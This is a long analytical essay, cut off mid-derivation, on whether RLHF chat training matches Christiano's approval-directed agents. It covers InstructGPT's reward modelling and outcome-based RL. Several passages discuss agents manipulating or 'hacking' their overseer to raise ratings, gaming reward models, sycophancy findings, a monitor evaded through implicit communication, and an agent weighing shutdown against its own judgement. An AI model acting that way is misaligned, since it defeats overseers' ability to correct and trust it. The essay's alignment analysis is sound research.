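# Was RLHF chat training ever approval-directed?

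## The claim that approval-direction was abandoned

Most early writing on advanced AI pictured an agent that has a goal and picks whatever actions lead to it. In 2014 Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, suggested approval-directed agents instead. For each available action, such an agent estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate that action after considering it at length, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. An approval-directed agent booking a flight makes each click because it expects the overseer to rate that click above the alternatives, and it has no further aim of getting the flight booked by any means that works. Christiano thought such agents would be easier to specify than goal-directed ones, and that mistakes in their design would do less harm.

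Approval-direction looks a good deal like the way companies went on to train chat assistants. They showed people pairs of answers, asked which was better, and trained the model towards the preferred answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2024, developers have trained models more and more on whether an answer is correct or a program runs. Whether this means they tried a cautious method and then dropped it for a more powerful one depends on what one means by approval-direction and on some details of both training methods.

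### Reinforcement learning in plain words

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) defines reinforcement learning as a setting in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions, interacts with an environment and receives evaluative feedback. The decisions are called actions, and the feedback is a number called the reward. An episode is one complete attempt, such as a single game of chess. The policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy so that actions that were associated with high reward become more probable. In chess, the rules determine the reward. For a language model, somebody has to choose where the reward comes from, and the two training methods at issue here differ mainly in that choice.

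With a language model, the policy is the model itself, but "action" can mean the next fragment of a word, a whole answer, or one step in a longer job, such as running a command on a computer. A chat answer is usually a short episode in which the model receives a question, writes a response, and gets one reward at the end. Repairing a software project for an hour is an episode with perhaps hundreds of steps. Rating "each action" is a very different job for an overseer in these cases.

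Preference training is RLHF as developers use it for chat models. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. The model writes two answers, and a rater picks the one that seems clearer and more sensible, without testing either method. Engineers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, on them. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), the most common kind of reward model predicts the probability that a piece of text is close to the text people preferred. The reward model then scores new answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards high scores, so raters' opinions reach the policy only through the reward model's predictions.

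In outcome-based RL, the reward depends on a checked result. If the user wants a program that sorts addresses by postcode, a computer runs the model's program against a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. No person has to read the code or like it. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same scheme for reasoning problems, with 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one, and nothing for the steps in between. This reward is imprecise when a task has many steps. In *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out that outcome-based methods such as GRPO, a common training algorithm, give every intermediate decision in an attempt the same credit, so a mistake in a successful attempt gets as much credit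 as the step that made up for it. Their own method, which assigns credit to each action separately, beat GRPO by 10.6% on average across three test environments.

Writers use the word "outcome" in two ways. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) counts any feedback that arrives only after the final output as outcome supervision, including a score for the overall quality of the model's reasoning. By that definition, the rater who picks a carpet answer is also supervising outcomes. Ought's statement of principles, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, describes a spectrum from direct supervision of human-understandable reasoning steps to end-to-end optimization with supervision of final results. Chat training is hard to place on this spectrum because the rater sees a finished text, which is a final result of sorts, but none of the consequences of following its advice. The claim that developers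 abandoned approval-direction relies on the narrower sense of "outcome", a result that someone or something has checked.

### From the 2014 proposal to reasoning models

Christiano's 2014 proposal described no working system. In 2017 he and several colleagues published a method for deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which they tried on simulated robots and video games. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) treats the 2017 paper as the point at which the evaluation signal became structurally separate from the acting policy. Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, and a team there finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

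In 2022, OpenAI applied the method at scale in InstructGPT and, at the end of the year, in ChatGPT. The same year, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which an AI system working from written principles provides some of the feedback in place of a person.

Training shifted quickly towards checked results. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced that RLHF pushes a model towards what looks good to people rather than towards solving the problem, and that a model trained on it for too long learns to game the reward model. He added that nobody had convincingly shown "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale, since it is hard to define an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke. On 12 September OpenAI released o1, which writes out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before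 it answers. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's statement that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought, but the statement left the exact rewards unclear. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in which the model learned directly from checked answers, and other developers adopted similar ones. Karpathy's doubt has held up poorly for mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. Jokes and article summaries are still difficult cases. *RLBFF* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another name for outcome-based RL, as limited in scope by its focus on correctness.

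### The argument

Put as an argument, the story has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Preference training was approval-directed. People rated what the model did, and training made the model do what they would rate highly.
2. Outcome-based RL is not approval-directed. The reward comes from a test or an answer key, whatever a person would think of the method.
3. Developers replaced preference training with outcome-based RL.

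So developers abandoned approval-direction.

This is a reconstruction. No author seems to have set out all three premises together, though several have come close to parts of them.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, came fairly close to this claim in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024). He wrote that the technology behind o1 "doubles down" on reinforcement learning and so brings back the old problem of having to specify human values exactly right. Before o1, he thought, language models did roughly what they appeared to be doing. GPT-4, asked for a plan to manufacture paperclips, did not suggest converting the solar system into them. Demski thus describes a departure from a safer regime, as the abandonment claim does, but he credits the earlier safety to the human concepts that models absorb from text and to reasoning that people could read and more or less trust, not to an overseer's approval.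 In the discussion below the post, one participant placed RLHF, with very dense feedback, at one end of a spectrum and chess, with feedback only at the end of a long game, at the other, and judged that o1 was moving towards chess. Another guessed that OpenAI had in fact graded o1's individual reasoning steps, which would make its feedback denser than that comparison suggests.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a post from the end of 2024, draws a sharper contrast between the two kinds of training. It accepts fine-tuning with RLHF as long as this does not dramatically raise a model's capabilities, and objects to "open-ended RL", meaning rewards for solving complex problems. When a commenter asked about the difference, the writer conceded that RLHF is technically a form of reinforcement learning too, but replied that solving hard problems rewards planning ahead and strategy, while producing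 a passage that a user will like mostly does not. The commenter was not persuaded. For a given level of capability, they preferred a weaker text generator with more reinforcement learning on top, because more of the reasoning would then happen in words that people can inspect. This exchange comes as close as any to the second and third premises, but the concern is again capability and planning. Neither side asked whether an overseer's predicted approval was guiding the model.

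Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the fullest recent discussion of approval-direction in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He wants to keep the idea but drop Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Christiano's scheme for building such agents, which he expects to fail. He never describes RLHF as approval-directed, though this would have been the natural place to do so if chat training had been a large-scale trial of the idea. He also draws a distinction, following Demski, that complicates that description. An agent that maximizes the output of a human evaluation has reason to manipulate or deceive the evaluator. An approval-directed agent submits its plans to the human as that human is now, so the plan "brainwash the human" scores badly because the human, not yet brainwashed, dislikes it. Both designs can use human raters, so their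 presence in chat training doesn't show which design it resembles.

It seems natural to call preference training approval-directed mostly because the two schemes are similar. Both rely on human ratings of what a model does, and Christiano proposed approval-direction and helped to invent RLHF. But he worked on RLHF as a basic first step, intending to move on to harder schemes in which AI systems would help people judge. Others see no special connection. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* called RLHF "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning", in which hired raters think for a few seconds about the task. If that is right, developers did not abandon approval-direction, because they had never adopted it.

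The argument may also work only by switching between two senses of "approval-directed". In a loose sense, the term could mean that human judgement supplies the reward. Preference training then easily qualifies and outcome-based RL does not, so the conclusion is that developers moved away from human judgement as a source of reward. But that conclusion is not about Christiano's proposal, which concerned how an agent chooses and what sort of rating it predicts. In the strict sense, the conclusion would be about his proposal, but nobody has supplied the argument needed to show that preference training was approval-directed.

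The claim that RLHF was replaced is at least too strong. *RLBFF* lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the main reinforcement learning methods in use after a model's initial training. According to the RLHF Book, reasoning models come from a combination of preference methods and training on verifiable tasks, and the latter runs much like RLHF with the reward model made optional. How far the balance has shifted between the two is harder to measure from outside the companies.

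### What hangs on the answer

Chat models are by far the largest experiment in training AI systems with human ratings. If preference training was approval-directed, their record is evidence about the 2014 proposal, and parts of that record are poor. In 2023 Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reported that five leading assistants consistently matched users' beliefs at the expense of the truth across four kinds of writing task. It traced this partly to the human preference data, in which people tended to favour responses that agreed with the user. More recently, *RLHS*, by Liang, Hu and colleagues, reported that RLHF can cause severe and systematic misalignment. They suspect this happens because raters must predict how an answer will turn out, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. Anyone who accepts the claim that approval-direction was abandoned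 has to count these results against approval-direction, and might conclude that developers were right to move on.

Someone who denies that chat training was approval-directed can set the same results aside. The proposal asked for the rating an overseer would give after long consideration, and a rater who picks the agreeable answer because it flatters him has not considered it for long. This reply is fair, but it also means that the successes of chat training don't count in the proposal's favor. GPT-4's sensible answer about paperclips would then be evidence only about models that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and approval-direction would still be what it was in 2014, an idea with arguments for it but no trial at scale.

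If developers had approval-direction and gave it up, a company could restore it by shifting its training towards human preferences, using tools it already has. If they never had it, more preference training would not produce it, and someone would first have to work out how to build it.

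## Approval-directed agents as Christiano defined them

Christiano published *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014. It describes an agent, Arthur, that takes the action it expects its human overseer, Hugh, would rate highest "if he considered it at length".

Christiano uses chess to show what Arthur gives up by not pursuing a goal of its own. Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may differ from the moves an optimal player would make. If Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins in thirty moves, but Hugh would still call it a blunder after studying it for hours, Arthur won't play it.

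Consequences matter under this rule only through Hugh's expectations. Christiano wants Hugh to rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences, so a chess overseer approves of moves because he thinks they help to win. Christiano expects approval-directed and goal-directed agents to rely on the same rules of thumb in many cases, perhaps most, but they differ where the overseer's expectations are wrong.

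An action therefore has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the lesser of their abilities limits Arthur's decisions. Christiano argues that building Arthur is still worthwhile, rather than having Hugh do the job himself, because the Hugh who sets this limit is hypothetical. The real Hugh can lie on the beach while many agents estimate what he would say. The hypothetical Hugh can think about each decision for longer than would be practical, using powerful computers, many assistants and even "the benefit of hindsight". He can also rate steps much smaller than a move, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore. If the program makes billions of these choices every second, and each one reflects long thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

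The overseer can also improve. Arthur might advise Hugh on how to define a better overseer, or act as overseer for a more powerful successor. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano answered researchers who objected that approval-directed decisions could never be better than the overseer's judgement. He replied that the overseer can consult another approval-directed agent, and that the scheme has a chance as long as the human and the AI together are smart enough to evaluate the action. He called this kind of bootstrapping central to his optimism.

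Other researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than good decisions, because there is far more evidence about what people want than about what they think of a machine's choices. Christiano thought the two kinds of learning complemented each other. An agent trying to please an alien overseer could watch the aliens, work out what they seem to value and help them get it. If it predicted that they would object to an action that seemed to serve those values, it would not take that action. An approval-directed agent can therefore reason a good deal about goals, as long as it does so to predict approval.

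### Learning the rating from examples

The rule doesn't specify how Arthur makes its estimates. In the easiest case Christiano considers, the programmer has a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer asks it how Hugh would rate each available action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, then takes the highest-rated action. In the hardest case, the system can learn only from labelled examples, and Hugh's ratings are its only definition of his approval.

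In this last version, Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and Hugh's ratings. At each step T, it takes the action a with the highest expected approval[T](a), Hugh's rating of a at that step, and then records its next observation. Hugh can rate any action at any step, including actions Arthur never took, and Arthur updates its model. He can also enter nothing, in which case Arthur acts on a prediction of the rating he would give.

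Christiano compared this with AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over time, and so has a reason to take control of whatever delivers that reward. He wrote that Arthur, by contrast, "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments". A reader replied that Arthur looked just like an AIXI that plans only one step ahead, and that it would show Hugh an argument that scrambled his mind so that he gave a high rating.

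Christiano's defence was that an action can affect a rating in two ways. It determines which action Hugh is rating, and it may also change Hugh. A reward maximizer takes advantage of both effects, but Arthur compares all its actions against the same prediction of Hugh. Suppose action X would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates Y 0.1 higher than X. A reward maximizer does X, because it receives a rating 0.1 higher than it would for Y. Arthur does Y, because the same prediction of Hugh always rates Y above X.

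This protection has a gap, which Christiano acknowledged. In his example, Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that the ordinary Hugh rates doing nothing at 0.8 and hacking at 0.1, while a hacked Hugh would rate them at 0 and 1. A one-step reward maximizer compares 0.8 with 1 and hacks. Arthur instead has to predict which Hugh will do the rating, which depends on what Arthur itself will do. If p is the probability that Hugh ends up hacked, doing nothing has an expected rating of 0.8(1 − p) and hacking has one of 0.1(1 − p) + p. Doing nothing rates higher when p is below about 0.41. Above that, Arthur's expectation that it will hack Hugh leads it to do so. Christiano said it was hard to know what would happen, and he relied more on two other precautions. The designer can keep each action too small to contain a whole attack, and can define approval as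 the rating Hugh would give if the action did not happen. Christiano did not want to use the learning-from-examples version where the stakes were high.

### Approval as a function

About a year after the first essay, Christiano stated the rule more formally in *Abstract approval-direction*. The agent picks the action a that maximizes V(a), a measure of how good the operator would judge that action to be "upon reflection". The rival design maximizes a utility function U, which measures how good the results are. Because both agents maximize a function, Christiano needed to explain why it matters whether that function applies to actions or to results.

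His main argument is that an overseer needs to know less to judge an AI system's actions than to define U. Defining U means judging whole futures, perhaps billions of years long and as strange to us as our world would be to the first farmers. To judge these properly, people would have to become much wiser and settle every open question about what they value. To judge an action well enough to guide the system, he argued, the overseer needs to know everything the system knows, but no more.

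Suppose an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could find out which with enough reflection and investigation, but the AI has to choose now. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. If that evidence makes box A 70% likely, an overseer who has thought about it for at least as long as the AI will approve of choosing A. Predicting what the overseer will think is then as good for the AI as predicting where the diamond is. The argument assumes that the overseer can access and understand everything the AI knows, and Christiano treats this as a key open question.

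If judging an action takes only this much reflection, people can actually do it with help from AI systems, and the designer can collect real ratings and train on them. Christiano thought this moved the idea from "very speculative" to something people could build with existing methods.

The function V also gives a simple account of correction. An agent that considered taking its user's brain apart to learn his preferences exactly could easily predict that he would disapprove. If he firmly tells the agent to switch off, and it believes it could serve him better by running on, its choice still depends on what he would approve of. He might make exceptions for extreme cases, but they would reflect his own judgement of what the agent knows. Christiano admitted that this passes the problem of self-doubt to the human overseer without explaining how a machine should reason about its own flaws.

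### A proposer, a challenger and an operator

In *Recent AI safety work*, Christiano said he was writing up a concrete architecture for approval-directed agents. He saw natural ways to build them from systems that answer questions or predict sequences, and thought that reinforcement learners might do as well, though with "different techniques". *Concrete approval-directed agents* contains the reinforcement-learning version. It has two learning algorithms, A and B, and a human operator, and the system goes through these steps each time it needs to act:

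1. A proposes an action. With probability 99%, the system carries it out at once and goes on to the next decision.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B does not, the system carries out the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
3. If B challenges, the system notifies the operator and asks her to score both A's proposal and B's challenge.
4. To reach her verdict, the operator may start up any number of further approval-directed agents, which look for faults in the proposal and weigh them. These helpers follow the same steps, except that B gets a chance to challenge every action they propose.
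5. The operator gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and gives B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system drops the proposal without acting on it and asks A for a new one.

If A makes 10,000 decisions, about 9,900 go straight through and about 100 reach B. If B challenges 20 of those, the operator judges those 20, and all of A's training signal comes from them. A still learns to choose every action as if it would be scored. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes the same arrangement more simply. The overseer reviews a small fraction of actions before the system takes them, and the system chooses each action for the approval it would get if the overseer reviewed it.

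Step 6 matters because of the hacking example. The operator scores a proposal based on its description, and the system never runs the plans she scores. A plan to seize her computer therefore can't raise A's score by succeeding. The description itself could still mislead her, and in the worst case viewing it could compromise her machine.

Christiano's scheme depended on three hopes. Explicability means that AI systems must be nearly as good at explaining their proposals as at making them. Efficacy means that the operator, with her helpers, must be able to judge those explanations as if she were as smart as the helpers. Soundness means that A must not be able to learn proposals that are bad but immune to criticism. To show how hard explaining would be, he gave the example that training a system to fly a drone by rewarding good flights is much easier than training it to tell an operator why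 a particular motor command suits a particular moment.

He stressed that someone could code this procedure immediately, which was unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI improved. He also expected it to perform worse than the best methods in most domains. An earlier draft included a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program that filtered the output of A and B before the operator saw it. He dropped it when he realized that A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, so its lower intelligence guaranteed little. He said this could be a bad omen of surprises to come.

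### What Christiano claimed and what worried him

Christiano favored approval-direction partly because it commits designers to few decisions in advance. A machine that has the wrong goals will generally try to keep them, and may never correct the mistake. He called this lock-in, and he also worried about subtler cases, such as a machine stuck with a bad decision theory or a bad attitude to infinite quantities. In an unforeseen situation, an approval-directed agent does what its overseer would most approve of, so its designers don't have to decide beforehand what it should do. It can also change how it reasons, or even who oversees it, if its current overseer would approve. This means that anyone who persuaded the overseer to hand over the role would also gain control of the agent.

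He also thought approval-directed agents would fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, and Hugh soon notices. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide it. This argument is convincing for a lazy overseer, but less so for one with a steady bias, because an agent that shares the bias will look fine to him. Christiano allowed for one bad case, in which Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake, but an overseer can also do a good deal of damage unintentionally.

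*Approval directed agents* ends with three big concerns. Christiano did not know whether an approval-directed agent could generally be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, or whether examples alone could define such an agent. He was cautiously optimistic about both. He was less sure whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it, and he thought this was probably the most important question to pursue. For instance, the agent, Arthur, might perform a calculation to better predict its overseer, Hugh, which is already a small goal.

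Christiano suggested making the internal steps approval-directed too, so that Arthur would perform the calculation because Hugh would rate performing it highly. Hugh will sometimes rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and an agent that simply maximizes his approval might search for such actions. Christiano thought the agent wouldn't do this if Hugh's approval also governed the search, because Hugh would disapprove. Not every step can be approval-directed, though. A program moves data from one register to another because that is the next instruction, and it can't consult Hugh first, since consulting him also involves moving data between registers. Christiano was content to leave simple routines like this outside Hugh's approval, and pointed out that goal-directed agents also rely on steps that aren't goal-directed.

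Christiano conceded in *In defense of maximization* that approval is a proxy, since nobody cares about approved actions as such, and that it is especially likely to diverge from good consequences at the extremes, where a maximizer searches. The highest-rated action might be the one that best exploits human gullibility. He hoped AI helpers would catch most of this and did not consider it a deal-breaker, but he would have been more comfortable with a system that did not use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

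In 2014, Christiano argued that a black-box search probably could not produce approval-directed agents, a worry that bears directly on chat training and that he later took back. A black-box search tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, but gives its designers little insight into how they work. Christiano's first reason was that data on approval are scarce. His second was that the search would shape the agent's internal workings to suit whatever measure of approval the designers used to select it. His third was that an agent that maximized approval in the tests might not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliable maximizers of it.

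In a note added to a later copy, he said he no longer agreed with that section's conclusions. He now felt that designers could probably build approval-directed agents from powerful black-box search or stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. His main priority had become handling this case or understanding exactly what the obstacle was. He did not rebut any of the three reasons in the note.

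### Five conditions

Christiano never drew up a list of requirements, and the proposal changed as he worked on it. This list is a reconstruction from his several versions:

- (a) The overseer judges an action before seeing its consequences.
- (b) The rating is approval on reflection, meaning the verdict the overseer would reach after long thought and with whatever help is needed.
- (c) The agent chooses an action because it predicts that the overseer would rate it highest.
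- (d) The agent chooses each action for that action's own rating, and ratings of later actions carry no weight.
- (e) In the stronger form of the proposal, the overseer's approval also governs the agent's internal steps.

Under the 2014 rule, an agent chooses actions by predicting how much a person would approve of them on reflection. The amount of reflection required varies between versions. Christiano worried that a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or decide that he was living in a simulation, so for early systems he preferred "a few hours". When he turned to training on actual ratings, he had in mind interactions between people and AI systems lasting perhaps a week. Both allow much more thought than a snap judgement. He also expected the overseer to rate with care, for example by punishing risky choices that happened to turn out well.

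The formula approval[T](a) most clearly shows the condition that each action is judged only by its own rating, because it contains no term for later steps. The two learners in the concrete version likewise try to maximize the score of each individual output. An agent that cared about later ratings would have a reason to use its current action to make the overseer more lenient in future, and a one-step horizon removes much of that reason. Christiano told a critic that a horizon of one step seemed to him "a lot less scary".

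The condition that judgement comes before consequences is the least secure on the list. The hypothetical Hugh of *Approval directed agents* may use hindsight, and in the learning-from-examples version he can enter ratings long after the event. Christiano also remarked in *Concrete approval-directed agents* that where direct feedback is available, the operator can let the AI do the task and then judge its performance. But the six-step procedure never carries out a proposal that the operator scores, and *In defense of maximization* places the review before the action. The chess example also seems to need the condition. If Hugh rated moves after seeing who won, he would give the baffling queen sacrifice top marks, and Arthur would be well on the way to becoming the optimal player Christiano contrasted him with. The condition therefore belongs on the list, though a reader who goes strictly by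 the 2014 rule could leave it out.

Approval of internal steps is optional in a different sense. Christiano wanted it where possible, as one of several safeguards against an agent that games its overseer, but he still described agents without it as approval-directed. A system that fails only this condition can therefore still fit his definition.

### A rule for choosing or a way of training

The versions also differ on whether approval-direction is a decision rule or a training scheme. The 2014 version is a decision rule in which Arthur estimates Hugh's rating of each action and acts on that estimate, and it doesn't specify how Arthur came to work this way. Demski's and Byrnes's picture of an agent that submits its plans to the human as he is now fits this reading. The six-step procedure is a training scheme in which the operator's payoffs train A to produce actions that would score well,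 whatever happens inside A when it produces them. The "original sense" of approval-direction could mean either.

An agent can fit either reading without fitting the other. If the payoffs have trained A to choose good actions by habit, and nothing inside it represents the operator's opinion, then A is approval-directed by the training reading. It isn't by the decision-rule reading, because no prediction of approval guides its choice. In the easy case from 2014, a programmer asks a question-answering system how Hugh would rate each action and picks the highest-rated one. That agent follows the decision rule exactly, even if nobody has trained it on Hugh's ratings.

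Christiano's own texts blur the line between approval-directed agents and agents trained on approval. In 2014 he allowed that an approval-directed agent might act on a simple heuristic without reasoning about approval at the time, if someone had chosen or refined the heuristic because it led to approved actions. On a generous reading, this includes a network that has learned many such heuristics in training. But he was talking about low-level decisions, in an agent that still consulted its estimate of Hugh's approval for larger ones, and in the same essay he denied that selecting for approved behaviour would reliably produce approval-directed agents. He dropped that denial in a later note, having come to think that training might produce an approval-directed agent, which is a weaker claim than that any agent trained on approval is one.

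## What preference training optimizes

### From ALBA to language models

In 2016 Christiano published ALBA, a scheme for maximizing approval while making the overseer stronger at each stage. A person trains a weak agent, thinks with it for longer to reach better decisions, and uses those decisions to train a stronger agent. The cycle then repeats. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) presented this as a way to build up reward functions for reinforcement learning, and called producing the reward function the key challenge. Christiano hoped to match any AI system people knew how to build with an aligned version that worked nearly as well, so that nobody would gain by skimping on safety. He later developed the cycle into Iterated Distillation and Amplification, which Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, treats as a foundation of Christiano's programme alongside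 approval-direction.

*ALBA*, a post on Christiano's scheme of the same name, objected that "aligned" has no meaning apart from an agent's capacity, so nobody can keep an agent aligned while increasing its capacity. *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano’s research agenda* argued that ALBA could match only systems that work by learning, not by search or logic, and that it rested on steps that were merely plausible. Christiano replied that learning was the dominant component of powerful AI, and so was both more urgent and easier to study.

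Any version of the plan requires a machine to learn from human judgements, which are expensive. Christiano wrote in 2023 that, before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that worried him. He worked on RLHF to make research on those problems possible. He first considered a demonstration with computer-generated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

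Christiano meant to repeat the work on language models by the middle of 2018, and to have a first prototype of amplification, the step in which person and machine think together, around the end of that year. Both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. An early language-model prototype in 2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then made the general case for learned rewards, which is that tasks like answering emails or running a business don't come with a score as games do. OpenAI's first language-model project followed in 2019, and a second refined the result until Christiano thought it was ready for production. By 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described RLHF as the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models.

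In the same 2023 account, Christiano described the simplest plausible strategies for alignment. In these strategies, people, perhaps with help from AI systems, evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and developers train the model to produce actions that score highly. He said he had believed this since 2015. This approach is very close to approval-direction, since consequences matter only through what the evaluators expect. But he didn't call it that, and a model can learn to produce highly rated actions without predicting anybody's opinion. The description therefore fits approval-direction as a way of training, but leaves open whether the trained model follows the 2014 decision rule.

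He also expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model that turned against its overseers might do damage before they could respond. Amplification was meant to help by giving raters assistance that would bring their quick ratings closer to what they would approve on reflection. RLHF was therefore the version he could build at the time, without that assistance.

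### Summed reward in 2017, a single reward in chat

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agents' behavior and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices by assigning a reward to each moment of behavior, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximize the total predicted reward.

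With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. Results on Atari were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, which was a good answer to the objection that human feedback took too much human time.

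Christiano and colleagues used ratings to teach the agent a goal. They wrote that people need to communicate "complex goals" to AI systems. Where a true score existed, they measured success by how close the agent came to it. They told contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened. In approval-direction, by contrast, the agent has no hidden score to recover, and only the overseer's opinion of the action counts.

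The reinforcement learning step moved the method further from the proposal. In the Atari games, training credited each action with later rewards too, discounted by 1% per step. A reward 100 steps away still counted at about 37% of its value. At roughly 15 steps a second, 100 steps is nearly seven seconds, about four times as long as any clip the contractors saw. The researchers also hid the ends of games from the agent, so play formed one continuous episode.

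In Seaquest, a submarine shoots at enemies and has to come up for air. Even if a contractor finds surfacing dull and prefers clips with shooting, the 2017 method can teach the agent to surface, because surfacing leads to more shooting later. Under Christiano's rule, the agent surfaces only if the overseer would approve of surfacing itself.

Chat training removed this difference, at least for single answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-wrote, describes its setting as a "bandit environment". Each episode consists of one response and one reward, so the model has no later reward to work towards. *Concrete approval-directed agents* had likewise assumed an episodic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a separate reward for each output.

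A 2019 discussion under the post *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) made the link to approval more explicit. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that maximizing approval involves only the immediate reward, and asked why this called for reinforcement learning, which mostly exists to assign credit across many steps. Christiano answered that the model still has to write its answer a word at a time, but that one could call the problem "contextual bandits" instead. He was talking about amplified overseers, not chat assistants, but the learning problem has the same form.

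In one respect the 2017 method is closer to Christiano's proposal than InstructGPT is, because its contractors judged the agent's behaviour throughout training. When the researchers collected judgements only at the start, the results could be bizarre. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which produced endless rallies. The operator in Christiano's proposal scores what the agent currently proposes, but most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were of responses from earlier models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Even so, InstructGPT's single reward per response seems to me the more important resemblance, because it changes what the training optimizes and not just how well the ratings cover the model's behaviour.

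### How InstructGPT learned from rankings

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, a model trained to continue internet text. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. All later training started from the resulting model.

The starting model then wrote several responses to each new prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. Ranking saves time because ordering four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ordering nine gives 36. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

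The next step turned the rankings into numbers. A reward model read a prompt and a response and gave the response a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. For each comparison, training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred response 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scored that response 1 point lower.

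Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore can't show that all the responses to a prompt were bad. An approval-directed agent wouldn't need that information, because it only has to know which action ranks highest.

The size of the gap between two responses' scores measures how reliably raters prefer one, and doesn't directly measure how much better they think it is. Suppose 95% of raters slightly prefer an answer with a friendlier closing line. The formula gives that answer a lead of about 2.9. If 60% prefer an answer that saves the user's carpet, because the remaining 40% miss the mistake in the alternative, the lead is only 0.4. Hugh, who rates each action from 0 to 1, could give the answer that ruins the carpet a much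 lower rating. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert makes a related criticism, that a reward model at best compresses many different considerations into one number.

In the last step, the model answered about 31,000 further prompts, with no human ratings at all, and the reward model scored its responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the policy to maximize the average, over the responses y that it writes, of

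r(y) − β log(policy(y) / start(y))

Here policy(y) is the probability the model now gives to a response, and start(y) is the probability the starting model gave it. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. If training makes a response ten times as likely, the penalty each time the model gives that response is β × 2.3, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues included this term to keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward model, whose scores are only estimates. Their main version also mixed in some ordinary training on internet text to recover abilities that reinforcement learning had damaged, which the derivation below leaves out.

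### The best policy under this objective

Suppose training has found the best possible policy for one prompt. Moving a little probability from one response to another then can't improve the objective. Adding probability to response y changes the objective at the rate

r(y) − β log(policy(y) / start(y)) − β

At the best policy this rate must be the same for every response, since otherwise shifting probability towards the response with the higher rate would help. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for the policy gives

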